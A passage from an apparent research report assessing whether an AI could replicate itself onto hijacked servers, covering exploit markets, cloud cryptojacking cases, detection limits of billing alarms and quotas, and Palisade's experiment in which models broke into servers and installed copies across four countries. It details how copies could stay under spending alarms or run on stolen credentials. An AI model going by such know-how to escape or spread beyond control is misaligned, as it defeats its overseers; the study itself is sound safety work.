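The rest of the work also seems to have been hard. After the leak, anyone could download EternalBlue, and many lone hackers might have enjoyed releasing a worm, yet the two big attacks came from states. Even North Korea's WannaCry was full of errors. In 2021, Chinese state hackers used the Exchange exploit against tens of thousands of organisations, and Microsoft considered it suitable for a worm, but no major worm followed. Quick patching probably helped, because owners had fixed 80% of the servers within 10 days of the patch's release and more than 92% within 23. That is far faster than the rates in the previous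 section, and it happened during a well-publicised emergency.

Replication probably depends on a narrower kind of exploit than this argument implies. An AI looking for somewhere to run has no use for an exploit that works on 10 million office computers. An exploit for a program found on 20,000 GPU servers would be far more useful, but it wouldn't meet the definition. Halstead and Righetti also leave out worms that change their methods after release, which might be able to spread using a collection of weaker exploits. The Toronto experiment, covered later, built a worm of this kind.

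### The survey and its forecasts

The two researchers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters replied. In the second, in December and January, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts replied.

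Respondents compared a world without further AI progress with one in which a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. Halstead and Righetti call the second scenario Elite Exploit Uplift. By default, respondents were to assume that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

A simple risk model accompanies the survey. It sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, p is the chance that it can build a destructive worm multiplied by the chance that at least one member would release it. Then:

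chance of an attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of an attack × damage if it happens

With the researchers' median figures and no further progress in AI, the formula gives a chance of about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. Lone professional hackers contribute almost nothing because, although they are very willing (85%), they have only a 0.1% chance of developing an elite exploit in a year, and an 8% chance of building the rest of the worm if somebody gives them an exploit.

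The total depends heavily on that 8%. If AI raises the first chance to 25% and changes nothing else, lone professionals add 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7%, and the total rises to about 6%. If AI can also do the rest of the work, they add 21% and the total is about 25%. Halstead and Righetti expect that an AI good at exploits would be good at the other programming too, which makes the larger figure more plausible. The calculation may still understate the risk, because it treats everyone in a class as equally able. Respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500 people, and one person is enough to create a worm.

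The table gives the respondents' own median answers about 2026.

| Question | Group | With Elite Exploit Uplift | Increase over no further AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | 41% | 3.5 times |
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | Superforecasters | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $67 billion | from $15 billion |
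| Expected damage from all such worms | Superforecasters | $33 billion | from $10 billion |

The researchers themselves find the starting damage figures implausible, since the record from 2009 to 2025 suggests about $1 billion a year. The ratios are probably more useful than the dollar amounts, but they come from very few people. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. All respondents first read a 16-page version of it. Halstead and Righetti had removed their own probabilities from this version, but it still explained the threat, so the respondents' agreement about the bottleneck is not fully independent. No one will ever be able to check most of the answers, because they concern a hypothetical world. The experts also disagreed widely on some points. Some put the chance that a state such as North Korea or Iran could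 develop an elite exploit within a year at 1 to 5%, and others put it at more than 50%.

In the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. According to the report, both forecasts now look conservative because of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026. In Anthropic's earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for known Firefox vulnerabilities twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 for the same vulnerabilities. It also found a way to take full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user. That exploit met every condition for an elite exploit except reach, because FreeBSD runs on too few machines.

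OpenAI's Astra has since crossed the company's Critical threshold, which describes much the same ability. But the threshold concerns what the model can do with the right tools and access, while Elite Exploit Uplift concerns how much a moderately skilled person could do with a model anyone can download.

### What brokers offer and what attackers use

One argument that elite exploits are hard to make is that they sell for high prices. Brokers buy zero-day exploits from the people who find them and resell them, mostly to governments. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* collects public price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $5 million to $7 million for an exploit that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner, and $5 million for an Android equivalent. Exploits for network devices such as firewalls sell for much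 less. The gap was even wider at the Russian broker Operation Zero in 2023. Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* reports that it offered up to $20 million for phone exploits but no more than $200,000 for exploits of two common brands of business firewall.

These are offers, and actual payments may differ. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price evidence by reliability and puts brokers' lists well below invoices and official disclosures. One of its better-supported figures is the $900,000 that the security company Azimuth received for getting into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. Public lists can also be too low. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive said its competitors were probably offering more than their lists showed.

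Attackers use far more zero-days against business products than against phones. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The table shows part of that count next to the public offers.

| Kind of product | Zero-days used in 2025 | Example of a public offer |
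|---|---|---|
| Business software and devices | 43 | up to $200,000 for a firewall (Operation Zero) |
| Phones | 15 | $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone (Crowdfense) |
| Browsers | fewer than 9 | $2 million to $3 million for Chrome (Crowdfense) |

The 43 were a record, both in number and as a share of the total. Not all of them were in servers, and about half (21) were in security and networking products. The 43 also exclude flaws in desktop operating systems, which Google counts as consumer products even though versions of them run on servers. The phone figure overstates the number of separate ways to break in, because a single attack on a phone may need three or more zero-days in a row.

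Google can count only zero-days that somebody has detected and disclosed, and it warns that attacks on network devices are especially easy to miss. For the first time, it traced more zero-days to spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Financially motivated criminals used nine, so some criminals can get zero-days for business products, even if they can't get elite exploits.

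### What a price measures

Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a vulnerability is worth what a buyer expects to gain from using it, and has no intrinsic price. In an invented example, two exploits each cost $150,000 to find. The first opens iPhones. A spy agency values that access at $1 million a month, expects it to last 8 months before Apple fixes the flaw, and sees a 75% chance that the exploit works as promised, so it would pay up to $6 million. The second opens a business firewall. Its buyer values the access at $40,000 a month for 6 months, with the same 75% chance, so it would pay up to $180,000. The first price is about 33 times the second, even though the two flaws were equally expensive to find.

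Exclusivity raises the price, because the more people use an exploit, the sooner somebody notices and fixes the flaw. Buyers pay less for good exploits than they would if they could test them, because a seller cannot easily prove that an exploit works without giving it away. The Shadow Brokers faced an extreme form of this problem in 2016, when they tried to auction their stolen NSA tools for $560 million and received bids of about $1,000. They had not said that EternalBlue was among the tools, losing bidders would not get their money back, and the police were likely to be watching. Halstead and Righetti think an exploit like EternalBlue would be worth about $10 million today.

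Changes in price are hard to interpret for the same reasons. In September 2019 the broker Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone ones for the first time. *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), from the EU's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, suggested that Android's security might have improved. But Paganini's *zerodium price list* (2019) reported that Zerodium had also cut its offer for one kind of iPhone exploit, citing market trends. A cut like that could mean weaker iPhones, more sellers or fewer interested buyers. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, notes that faster updates shorten an exploit's useful life and increase the broker's risk, which should lower its value, yet the top offers have risen.

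Prices give some indication of how hard exploits are to find. If people regularly sell a kind of exploit for $200,000, finding one must usually cost them less than that. An offer that nobody accepts suggests that finding one costs more. In 2016 Google ran a six-month contest with a first prize of $200,000 for taking over Android phones remotely, and received no valid entry. Public price lists do not show which offers sellers accepted, so they do not firmly establish an upper or lower limit on the cost.

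Halstead and Righetti make a better argument from supply. There are so many ordinary professional hackers that if they could develop elite exploits, some would sell them and prices would collapse. Prices in the millions do suggest that few people can develop such exploits, but this applies mostly to phones, whose exploits sell for the most. Offers for exploits of firewalls, which stand in front of servers, are much lower and don't give comparable reassurance.

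### Cheaper ways in

A high price for zero-days does not make a server safe, because an intruder can choose the easiest way in. The exploits in the two worms had cost the NSA a great deal, but North Korea and Russia got them free and used them on a flaw that already had a fix. NotPetya had the passwords to patched machines, so it needed no software flaw to enter them. High zero-day prices mean that one remaining route into a fully patched server with well-protected accounts is expensive, but they have almost no bearing on the security of a neglected server. An AI in search of computing power can use any suitable server, so high prices for exploits against the best-protected systems would not slow it much while neglected ones remain.

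AI also makes past prices a less reliable guide to future protection. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost $182,000 to $910,000 to develop, assuming that one to five people worked on it for a year. The several hundred attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox cost about $4,000. This comparison favors the model, because Anthropic had given it the vulnerabilities and switched off some of the browser's protections. Mythos, however, has worked on fully protected systems. In one test it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the fix's release. Brokers' price lists may be slow to reflect this change, because an AI that finds its own exploits does not buy or sell them.

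Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, especially if they get access first. Halstead and Righetti still expect attackers to gain more in the first two weeks to three months after such a model's release, because AI speeds up writing exploits and fixes more than it speeds up installing the fixes. They think the advantage could start to shift to defenders after 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old software with versions that AI has checked before release. Servers that nobody updates would keep their old flaws.

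## Hijacked cloud accounts and GPU clusters before AI agents

Criminals who mine cryptocurrency have been taking over other people's computers for years, and they are the closest human precedent for an AI looking for somewhere to run. Mining means making huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever guesses right earns new coins. The computers can cost far more than the coins are worth, in which case mining is profitable only if someone else pays for them. Joshua Armbrust mined on a former employer's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account between December 2020 and May 2021. He made just over $7,000 and cost the company more than $45,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025).

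### The Capital One breach

In 2019 Paige Thompson, an engineer who had left Amazon more than two years earlier, broke into the cloud accounts of AWS customers, including the bank Capital One. A jury convicted her in 2022, and the government appealed against her light sentence, so court documents describe the case in detail. According to the federal appeals court ruling *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Ninth Circuit, 2025), she obtained the credentials of at least 200 organisations and copied data from at least 30. She took the personal details of 98 million Americans from Capital One alone.

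According to the US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (2021), customers had misconfigured the firewalls on their rented servers, which let Thompson obtain credentials for their accounts. The victims included a state agency, a public university, a foreign telecommunications group and a company that sells threat protection.

Thompson took computing power as well as data. She used the credentials to create virtual servers in customers' accounts (a virtual server is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer) and installed cryptocurrency mining software on them. She received the coins, while the customers were charged for the servers. This matters more for replication than the stolen data does, because an intruder with a powerful enough cloud credential doesn't have to find a reachable GPU server. If the account's limits allow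 it, the provider will start one on request, even if the account's owner has never used a GPU.

According to the indictment, the mining began by March 10, 2019, and continued until at least August 5, nearly five months later. The FBI arrested Thompson in July, so some of the software apparently kept mining after her arrest.

According to the appeals court, the customers' bills had risen sharply, but Thompson's own messages led to her arrest. In June 2019 she wrote about the stolen data to a security professional, who told Capital One, and the bank called the FBI. If she had told nobody, the mining servers might have run for longer.

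The appeals court put the damage at $40 million or more. The prosecutor put it above $250 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*. Both figures include the data theft, so they don't measure how much computing power she took. Burnson (2022) reported in *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* that Capital One, the customer, paid about $80 million in fines and $190 million in settlements.

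### Ray clusters left open to the internet

Ray is a free program, designed for closed networks, that spreads AI work over a group of computers called a cluster. Anyone who can reach an unprotected cluster's control panel can run work on the cluster without a password. Ray's maintainers regard this as a feature and tell users to keep clusters off the open internet, but many users don't. Public databases list the open control panel as a critical vulnerability, but because the maintainers dispute that, they have never released a fix. An owner who installs every update the day it appears can still have an open cluster, so the patching figures given earlier don't measure this kind of exposure.

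The first known wave of attacks lasted from September 2023 to March 2024, according to De Yeager, in *ShadowRay 2.0*. The security company Oligo found thousands of compromised Ray servers at the time. A second wave came to light in November 2025. In Oligo's report on it, *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) think it may have begun in September 2024. It was still going on when they published, so it had lasted up to 14 months. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has reason to stress their size, but it also gives details that outsiders can check.

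The attackers looked for clusters with Nvidia processors, and some of the clusters they hijacked had A100s, which can run Qwen3.6-27B. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines, which Lumelsky and Elbaz value at $3 million to $4 million a year. That is less than 50 cents an hour for each machine, while they put the rental price of a single A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the machines must have been ordinary servers. The full $4 million would rent about 150 A100s for a year.

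Other figures on scale are less reliable. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first wave. But they also call the increase tenfold, which would put the earlier count above 20,000. Researchers set up some of the exposed servers as decoys, and Oligo confirmed that some were vulnerable or already compromised but did not specify how many. The attackers could have controlled anywhere from dozens to many thousands of GPU servers.

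Two features of the campaign resemble autonomous replication. The attackers used hijacked clusters to find and attack others, so the campaign spread partly like a worm. They also needed only one open control panel to take over every machine in a cluster, because Ray is designed to send work to all of them and the cluster has no segmentation to stop someone who controls the panel.

On one server, the attackers could also reach 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Other servers held cloud credentials and passwords for databases in daily use. An AI that broke into such a cluster might find the weights of other models and credentials it could use to break into more systems.

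Several criminal groups fought over the same clusters, shutting down one another's miners and trying to lock their rivals out. An AI looking for badly defended GPU servers would find some already occupied by people who check for competitors and know how to remove them. Owners can't rely on this competition as a defence, but it does reduce the number of unoccupied machines.

Oligo reported the attackers to GitLab, the code-sharing site they used to distribute their software, and GitLab removed their account on November 5, 2025. Five days later they resumed on GitHub, a similar site. Their mining output kept growing until Oligo reported them again. GitHub blocked that account on November 17, but they opened a new one within two hours. The removals interrupted the distribution of new software but left the exposed clusters open, so the attackers could target them again.

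Oligo at first described the 2025 attackers as entirely new. By August 2026 it had linked the campaign to a group called TeamPCP and to mining equipment in use since 2020, according to Mascellino (2026), in *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation*. If the link is right, the operation has survived for about six years. In November 2026, more than three years after the first wave began, miners were still getting onto GPU machines through exposed Ray software, according to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026).

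### Who has to secure what

Cloud providers and their customers divide the work of security, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider protects the buildings, the physical machines, the software that separates one customer's virtual servers from another's, and the system that checks logins. The customer decides who can log in, what each credential allows, and which services can be reached from the internet. The customer usually also has to install security updates on rented servers.

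A well-defended provider can therefore host badly defended accounts. Its systems accept commands from anyone with valid credentials, and a thief's order for ten new servers looks much like the owner's. The indictment of Thompson described the fraud as implicitly claiming, by sending commands with stolen credentials, to be a user with permission to send them. The provider can look for unusual behaviour, but it can't block every unusual order without also blocking orders from customers whose business has suddenly grown.

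Under this division, the customers' settings were mainly at fault in the Capital One case. Fault is harder to assign in the Ray case, because the users left their clusters open against the maintainers' advice, but the maintainers shipped a program that required no password. The companies that rented out the machines did nothing obviously wrong in either case.

The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft resulted from the provider's own security failures. A Chinese espionage group known as Storm-0558 obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to certify that a user had logged in. With it, the group could forge proof of login for other people's accounts. It read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US Secretary of Commerce, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Cyber Safety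 Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written for the US government, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it was still valid in 2023. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for organisations' accounts too. Strong passwords and careful settings would not have protected any customer. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. The board considered failures of this sort avoidable because other large cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack.

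Storm-0558 wanted email, and there is no evidence that it took computing power. But a similar failure in the login system for rented servers could expose even careful customers' accounts. That would be far more useful to a replicating AI than one customer's mistake. Such a failure is probably also much harder to bring about, since the group behind this intrusion had been active for more than 20 years.

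In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud, and took their data. Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that their data might be exposed, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant found no sign of a breach at Snowflake itself and traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials. The thieves extorted more than $2 million from the victims, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*.

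Malware had collected the passwords from infected computers, some as early as 2020, and about 80% of the accounts had been exposed before (SecurityWeek). The affected accounts lacked multifactor authentication, the stolen passwords still worked, and no rule limited logins to trusted locations (Cybersecurity Dive). Mandiant's investigators saw nothing novel or sophisticated in the campaign (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

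The customers could have prevented these thefts with settings that Snowflake already offered but did not require. After the attacks, Snowflake began planning to require stronger controls. A provider that makes safe settings compulsory protects thousands of accounts, including those of customers who never read security advice. Because an AI can use any account, a provider's defaults may limit replication more than anything a careful customer does.

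### What causes cloud break-ins now

The table shows how intruders got into the cloud systems of Google's customers in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026).

| Way in | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in other companies' software | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21.0% |
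| Control panels and interfaces left open | 11.8% | 4.9% |

Google suggests that its safer defaults and better protection of credentials may have made the easier ways in unavailable and pushed attackers towards software flaws. It has an interest in that explanation, and in stressing that nobody breached its core infrastructure. Another explanation is that a few serious flaws became public late in the year. One of them, React2Shell, was in a popular tool for building websites, and attackers installed miners through it within about 48 hours of its publication.

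The percentages also seem to rest on few cases. Every figure for the first half is a multiple of 1/34, which is consistent with a count of only 34 incidents, and the later figures are consistent with a count of 81. If those are the real counts, cases involving software flaws rose from one to 36. That is still a large change, but a cluster of attacks through one or two flaws could account for much of it. Google warns that the data cover a subset of activity and may not represent all customers.

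Figures in the same report from Mandiant, which Google owns, suggest the opposite. Identity problems, such as stolen passwords or deceived help-desk staff, gave attackers entry in 83% of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in major cloud and online software services in the second half of 2025. Software flaws did so in only 2%. *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (Coker, 2026) also describes a continuing shift to attacks on identity.

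The two sets of figures probably describe different crimes. Companies call in Mandiant after serious incidents, and in 73% of these cases the intruders were after data. A small company with a miner on one server is more likely to delete the server than to hire investigators. Google's own figures cover software running on customers' rented servers, where miners are common. These figures are probably the better guide to an intruder that wants processors, though the sample looks small.

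Google advises customers to block a newly published flaw within 24 hours, for example with a filter in front of the server, and to install the full fix within 72. The miners who used React2Shell took about 48 hours, so an owner who met only the 72-hour target would have been too late to stop the fastest of them. The Qualys figures for the first week show that few owners come close to either target.

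### What stopped the miners

Customers can set a billing alarm that warns them when spending passes a chosen amount. A quota blocks any request that would take an account over a set number of servers or GPUs. Owners and providers can also monitor what the machines are doing, and a provider can suspend the account.

None of the mining cases described here is known to have ended because of an alarm or a quota. Thompson revealed her own activity. Digital Trends' *An Amazon crypto scam left its victim with a $45,000 bill* describes how Jonny Platt, who runs a small software company, learned from that bill one December that someone had been mining on his AWS account for several weeks. Armbrust kept returning to his former employer's account for about five months.

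These cases make server security look weaker than it is, though. If an alarm stops a miner within an hour, the victim loses a few dollars and nobody writes an article or brings a prosecution. The public record consists mostly of thefts that the protections failed to stop, so we can't tell from it how often they work.

The sums stolen give a rough idea of how many AI copies such thefts could support. The two H100s that run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Armbrust's $45,000, spread over five months, would have kept one or two copies running throughout. If Platt's intruder mined for four weeks, the same amount would have kept about eight to thirteen copies running. Even four weeks would be a long lifetime for a copy when estimating the reproduction number, since 14 days were enough for growth in the first section's invented example.

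How well a spending alarm works depends on how much the victim normally spends. Suppose a small company spends $2,000 a month and a large one $1 million, and both have an alarm that sounds when the month's total exceeds the normal amount by 20%. One copy of the model adds $3,600 to $5,760 a month. If it starts on the first of the month, the small company's alarm sounds between the 10th and the 13th. At the large company, an intruder could run about 35 copies without setting off the alarm, even at the higher price. Daily alarms for each type of server would catch the copies much sooner in both cases, particularly if the company doesn't normally rent GPUs.

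A quota of zero GPUs gives stronger protection to a company that doesn't need any. An intruder with ordinary credentials can't start a GPU server in the company's account, and one with administrator credentials has to ask the provider for a higher limit, which the provider can refuse. AI companies and research laboratories have large quotas because they use many GPUs, so quotas protect their accounts least.

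Quotas and billing alarms do little to protect an exposed Ray cluster, because the owner already pays for the machines by the hour and a miner running on them adds little or nothing to the bill. Owners have to notice the extra load, which monitoring can miss. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while a miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. An intruder who controls a machine can falsify its readings, so owners need at least one measurement taken from outside it, such as network traffic or power use.

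Suspending a hijacked account stops the attacker quickly, but it also shuts down the victim's legitimate business. Providers can act more freely against accounts that criminals opened by fraud. The cryptocurrency miner Charles Parks cheated two providers out of more than $3.5 million of computing power, according to the US Department of Justice.

### How far mining resembles running a model

Cryptocurrency mining is easy to divide among machines because each makes its own guesses, and losing one machine loses only its output. Criminals can therefore use thousands of weak computers in different countries. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reported on one such operation. The Ray attackers' software rated any machine with eight ordinary processor cores and full administrator rights as excellent, though most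 such machines would be useless for a large model.

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of one machine, or of several machines with very fast links between them. Splitting a model over the open internet is possible but slow, because a model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and each token has to pass through every part of the model before the next can start. Suppose that somebody spreads the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B over 16 hijacked computers with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory each, and that passing data from one to the next takes 0.04 seconds. Then:

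time per token = 16 × 0.04 = 0.64 seconds

The chain would take almost 18 hours to finish a task that needs 100,000 tokens, even if the computing took no time. A GPU server generating 50 tokens a second would finish in about 33 minutes. The chain could work on many tasks at once, so its total output would fall less than its speed on any single task, but the delay would badly handicap an AI trying to break into a server before the owner reacts.

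The chain is also fragile. If each of the 16 computers has a 95% chance of staying available for a day, the chance that they all do is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. The model would stop within a day more than half the time, unless it had spare machines that already held the missing parts. A miner with the same computers would lose about 5% of its output.

The number of machines that criminals have hijacked for mining therefore overstates how many a large model could use, though the gap is smaller for smaller models. The comparison holds much better for Ray clusters than for mining in general. Machines in a Ray cluster already have fast connections and software that divides AI work among them, so an intruder gets nearly everything a large model needs in one place.

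The miners may also have persisted more because of people than because of their software. After each removal, somebody set up new accounts and repaired the operation, although the last recovery was so fast that Lumelsky and Elbaz suspected automation. An AI would have to do this work itself or have a human helper. The style of the attackers' code suggested that a language model had written parts of it.

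Criminals have since begun to steal access to AI services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes how they run AI models through hijacked cloud accounts, costing victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, and trade the credentials on underground markets. Stolen access could let a replicating AI operate from servers that lack the memory to run its model. The harness is small enough for almost any server, and it can send requests to a model in the provider's data centre. The copy would not need its own weights or GPUs, but it would stop working as soon as the provider noticed the theft and cancelled the credential.

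## Palisade's 2026 experiment: models that break in and copy themselves

The miners in the previous section moved small programs from server to server, and people repaired the operation whenever somebody shut it down. A language model that spreads itself has to move far more data and make the repairs itself. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai first tested only the copying. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they gave 32 models access to a second machine and told each one to set up a working copy of itself there. Eleven of them could do it. Each model had ten trials, and the success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

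OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete only a few of the steps. Yet those models ranked well above the models tested at Fudan on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues point out that the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the tests, and a poor harness can make a model look less capable than it is. In further trials at Fudan, some models also succeeded on machines with missing software, a restricted network connection and too little disk space. But none of the models had to break in, so the results depended little on server security.

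In May 2026, Palisade Research, a security research lab, added breaking into servers to tests of AI self-replication. The hardware figures in the first section come from this study, by Air and colleagues.

### Targets with one easy flaw

The researchers ran most of the tests on a single GPU server with two isolated compartments, one for the AI agent and one for a web application they had built as a target. Each application had one easily exploited flaw of a common type. It also stored the login details for its machine, so an agent that got into the application could then take full control of that machine.

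Palisade told the agent which target to break into and to set up a copy there, but the agent had to find the flaw and work out how to use it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The copy didn't have to attack anything itself, except in separate tests of whether copies could make further copies.

The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Air and colleagues treat the Claude and GPT runs as an upper estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch up. The runs also show that a Claude model can install another company's model on a hijacked server, which would help someone releasing a worm.

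The models sometimes refused the task, and the main results exclude those runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it cooperated and in 72% of all runs. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures.

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a study of capability, and the refusals were inconsistent anyway. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second, and 78% of the time in tests with a third. The researchers suspect that one target's name triggered refusals. Refusals that depend on such details give server owners little protection.

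### Breaking in and installing a copy

The table shows how many runs reached each stage, without refusals. "Full control" means administrator rights over the target machine.

| Model | Runs | Full control of the target | Weights moved to the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
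| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in every run. It usually failed afterwards, when it had to move 119 gigabytes of weights. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in most runs but rarely got the new copy to answer. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, could do both. The overall success rate is the product of two chances:

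success rate = chance of taking control × chance of completing the copy after that

Opus 4 took control of the server in 100% of runs and installed a model in 6% of those, so its overall success rate was 6%. Opus 4.6 took control in 97% of runs and installed a model in 83% of those, for an overall rate of 81%. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore comes entirely from greater skill at installing a model. The rate of taking control was already 100% for Opus 4, and it fell slightly for Opus 4.6 because of a single failed run.

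The experiment therefore gives no estimate of the effect of better security. If stronger defences had cut the chance of taking control to 10%, Opus 4.6 would have succeeded in about 8% of runs, and if they had cut it to 1%, in about 0.8%. The targets were too easy to show which figure is closer to the truth, or whether Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 would have been equally good at breaking into harder ones.

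Some of the smaller open-weight models, which fit on cheaper hardware, often failed to take control of the same targets even when the flaw was simple, but their next version did better. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took control in 36% of runs, and its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did so in 81%.

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of runs, which Air and colleagues take to mean that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 was clearly better at taking control (94% against 58%), which is the part of the task that a server's defences affect most. Qwen3.6-27B completed a larger share of the copies once it had control, though its installation was also easier, since it was copying its own 27 billion parameters while GPT-5.4 was installing a model with 122 billion.

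The open-weight models worked in two stages because a single session could run out of context. One agent broke in and then had to start a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15 of them. Nobody had tuned the harness or further trained the models for this task, so a determined person could probably get better results from the same models. Most later failures came from transfers that timed out or sessions that ran out of context, which the researchers consider practical problems more than limits of ability.

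Each model had few runs. With 36 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. Chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between the Claude generations, but it may explain the difference between GPT-5.4 (33%) and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (19%).

### Copies that make copies

A population can grow only if the copies can replicate too. To test whether they could, the researchers saved the state of a machine after a successful run and had the copy on it attack a new target with a different flaw. They then did the same with a copy from the second round. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 19% of runs in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third.

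The copies broke in at least as often as the original had, gaining full control in 94% and 96% of runs. But once they had control, they completed the next copy only 9% of the time in the second round and 7% in the third, compared with 30% for the original in the first. The makeshift setup that each copy inherited may have made the next installation harder, though the change of target could also have contributed. Air and colleagues conclude that copies mostly keep the original's abilities, which fits the break-in results better than the installation results. If the three rates held along a single line of descent, about one line in 900 would get through all three rounds on the first try.

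The researchers also tested whether a model could keep copying itself from server to server, using rented machines in four countries. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and gave it one instruction, and nobody intervened after that. It broke into a server in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to one in India. Each server had a different security flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after the third copy, which was working and could have continued.

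This single successful run proves that such a chain is possible but doesn't show how often one would succeed. At the 33% rate from the main tests, three hops in a row would work about once in 27 tries. The researchers had also made the next target reachable from each machine under a known name. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade found that crossing borders was no harder for the agent than moving between machines in one region. But anyone trying to shut the copies down would have to deal with several legal systems.

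Palisade also published a simulator that extends the measured rates to a world with an unlimited supply of targets. In one scenario, The Decoder reports, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The researchers call this an upper limit. A simple calculation gives about the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 in each of 16 rounds:

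1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000

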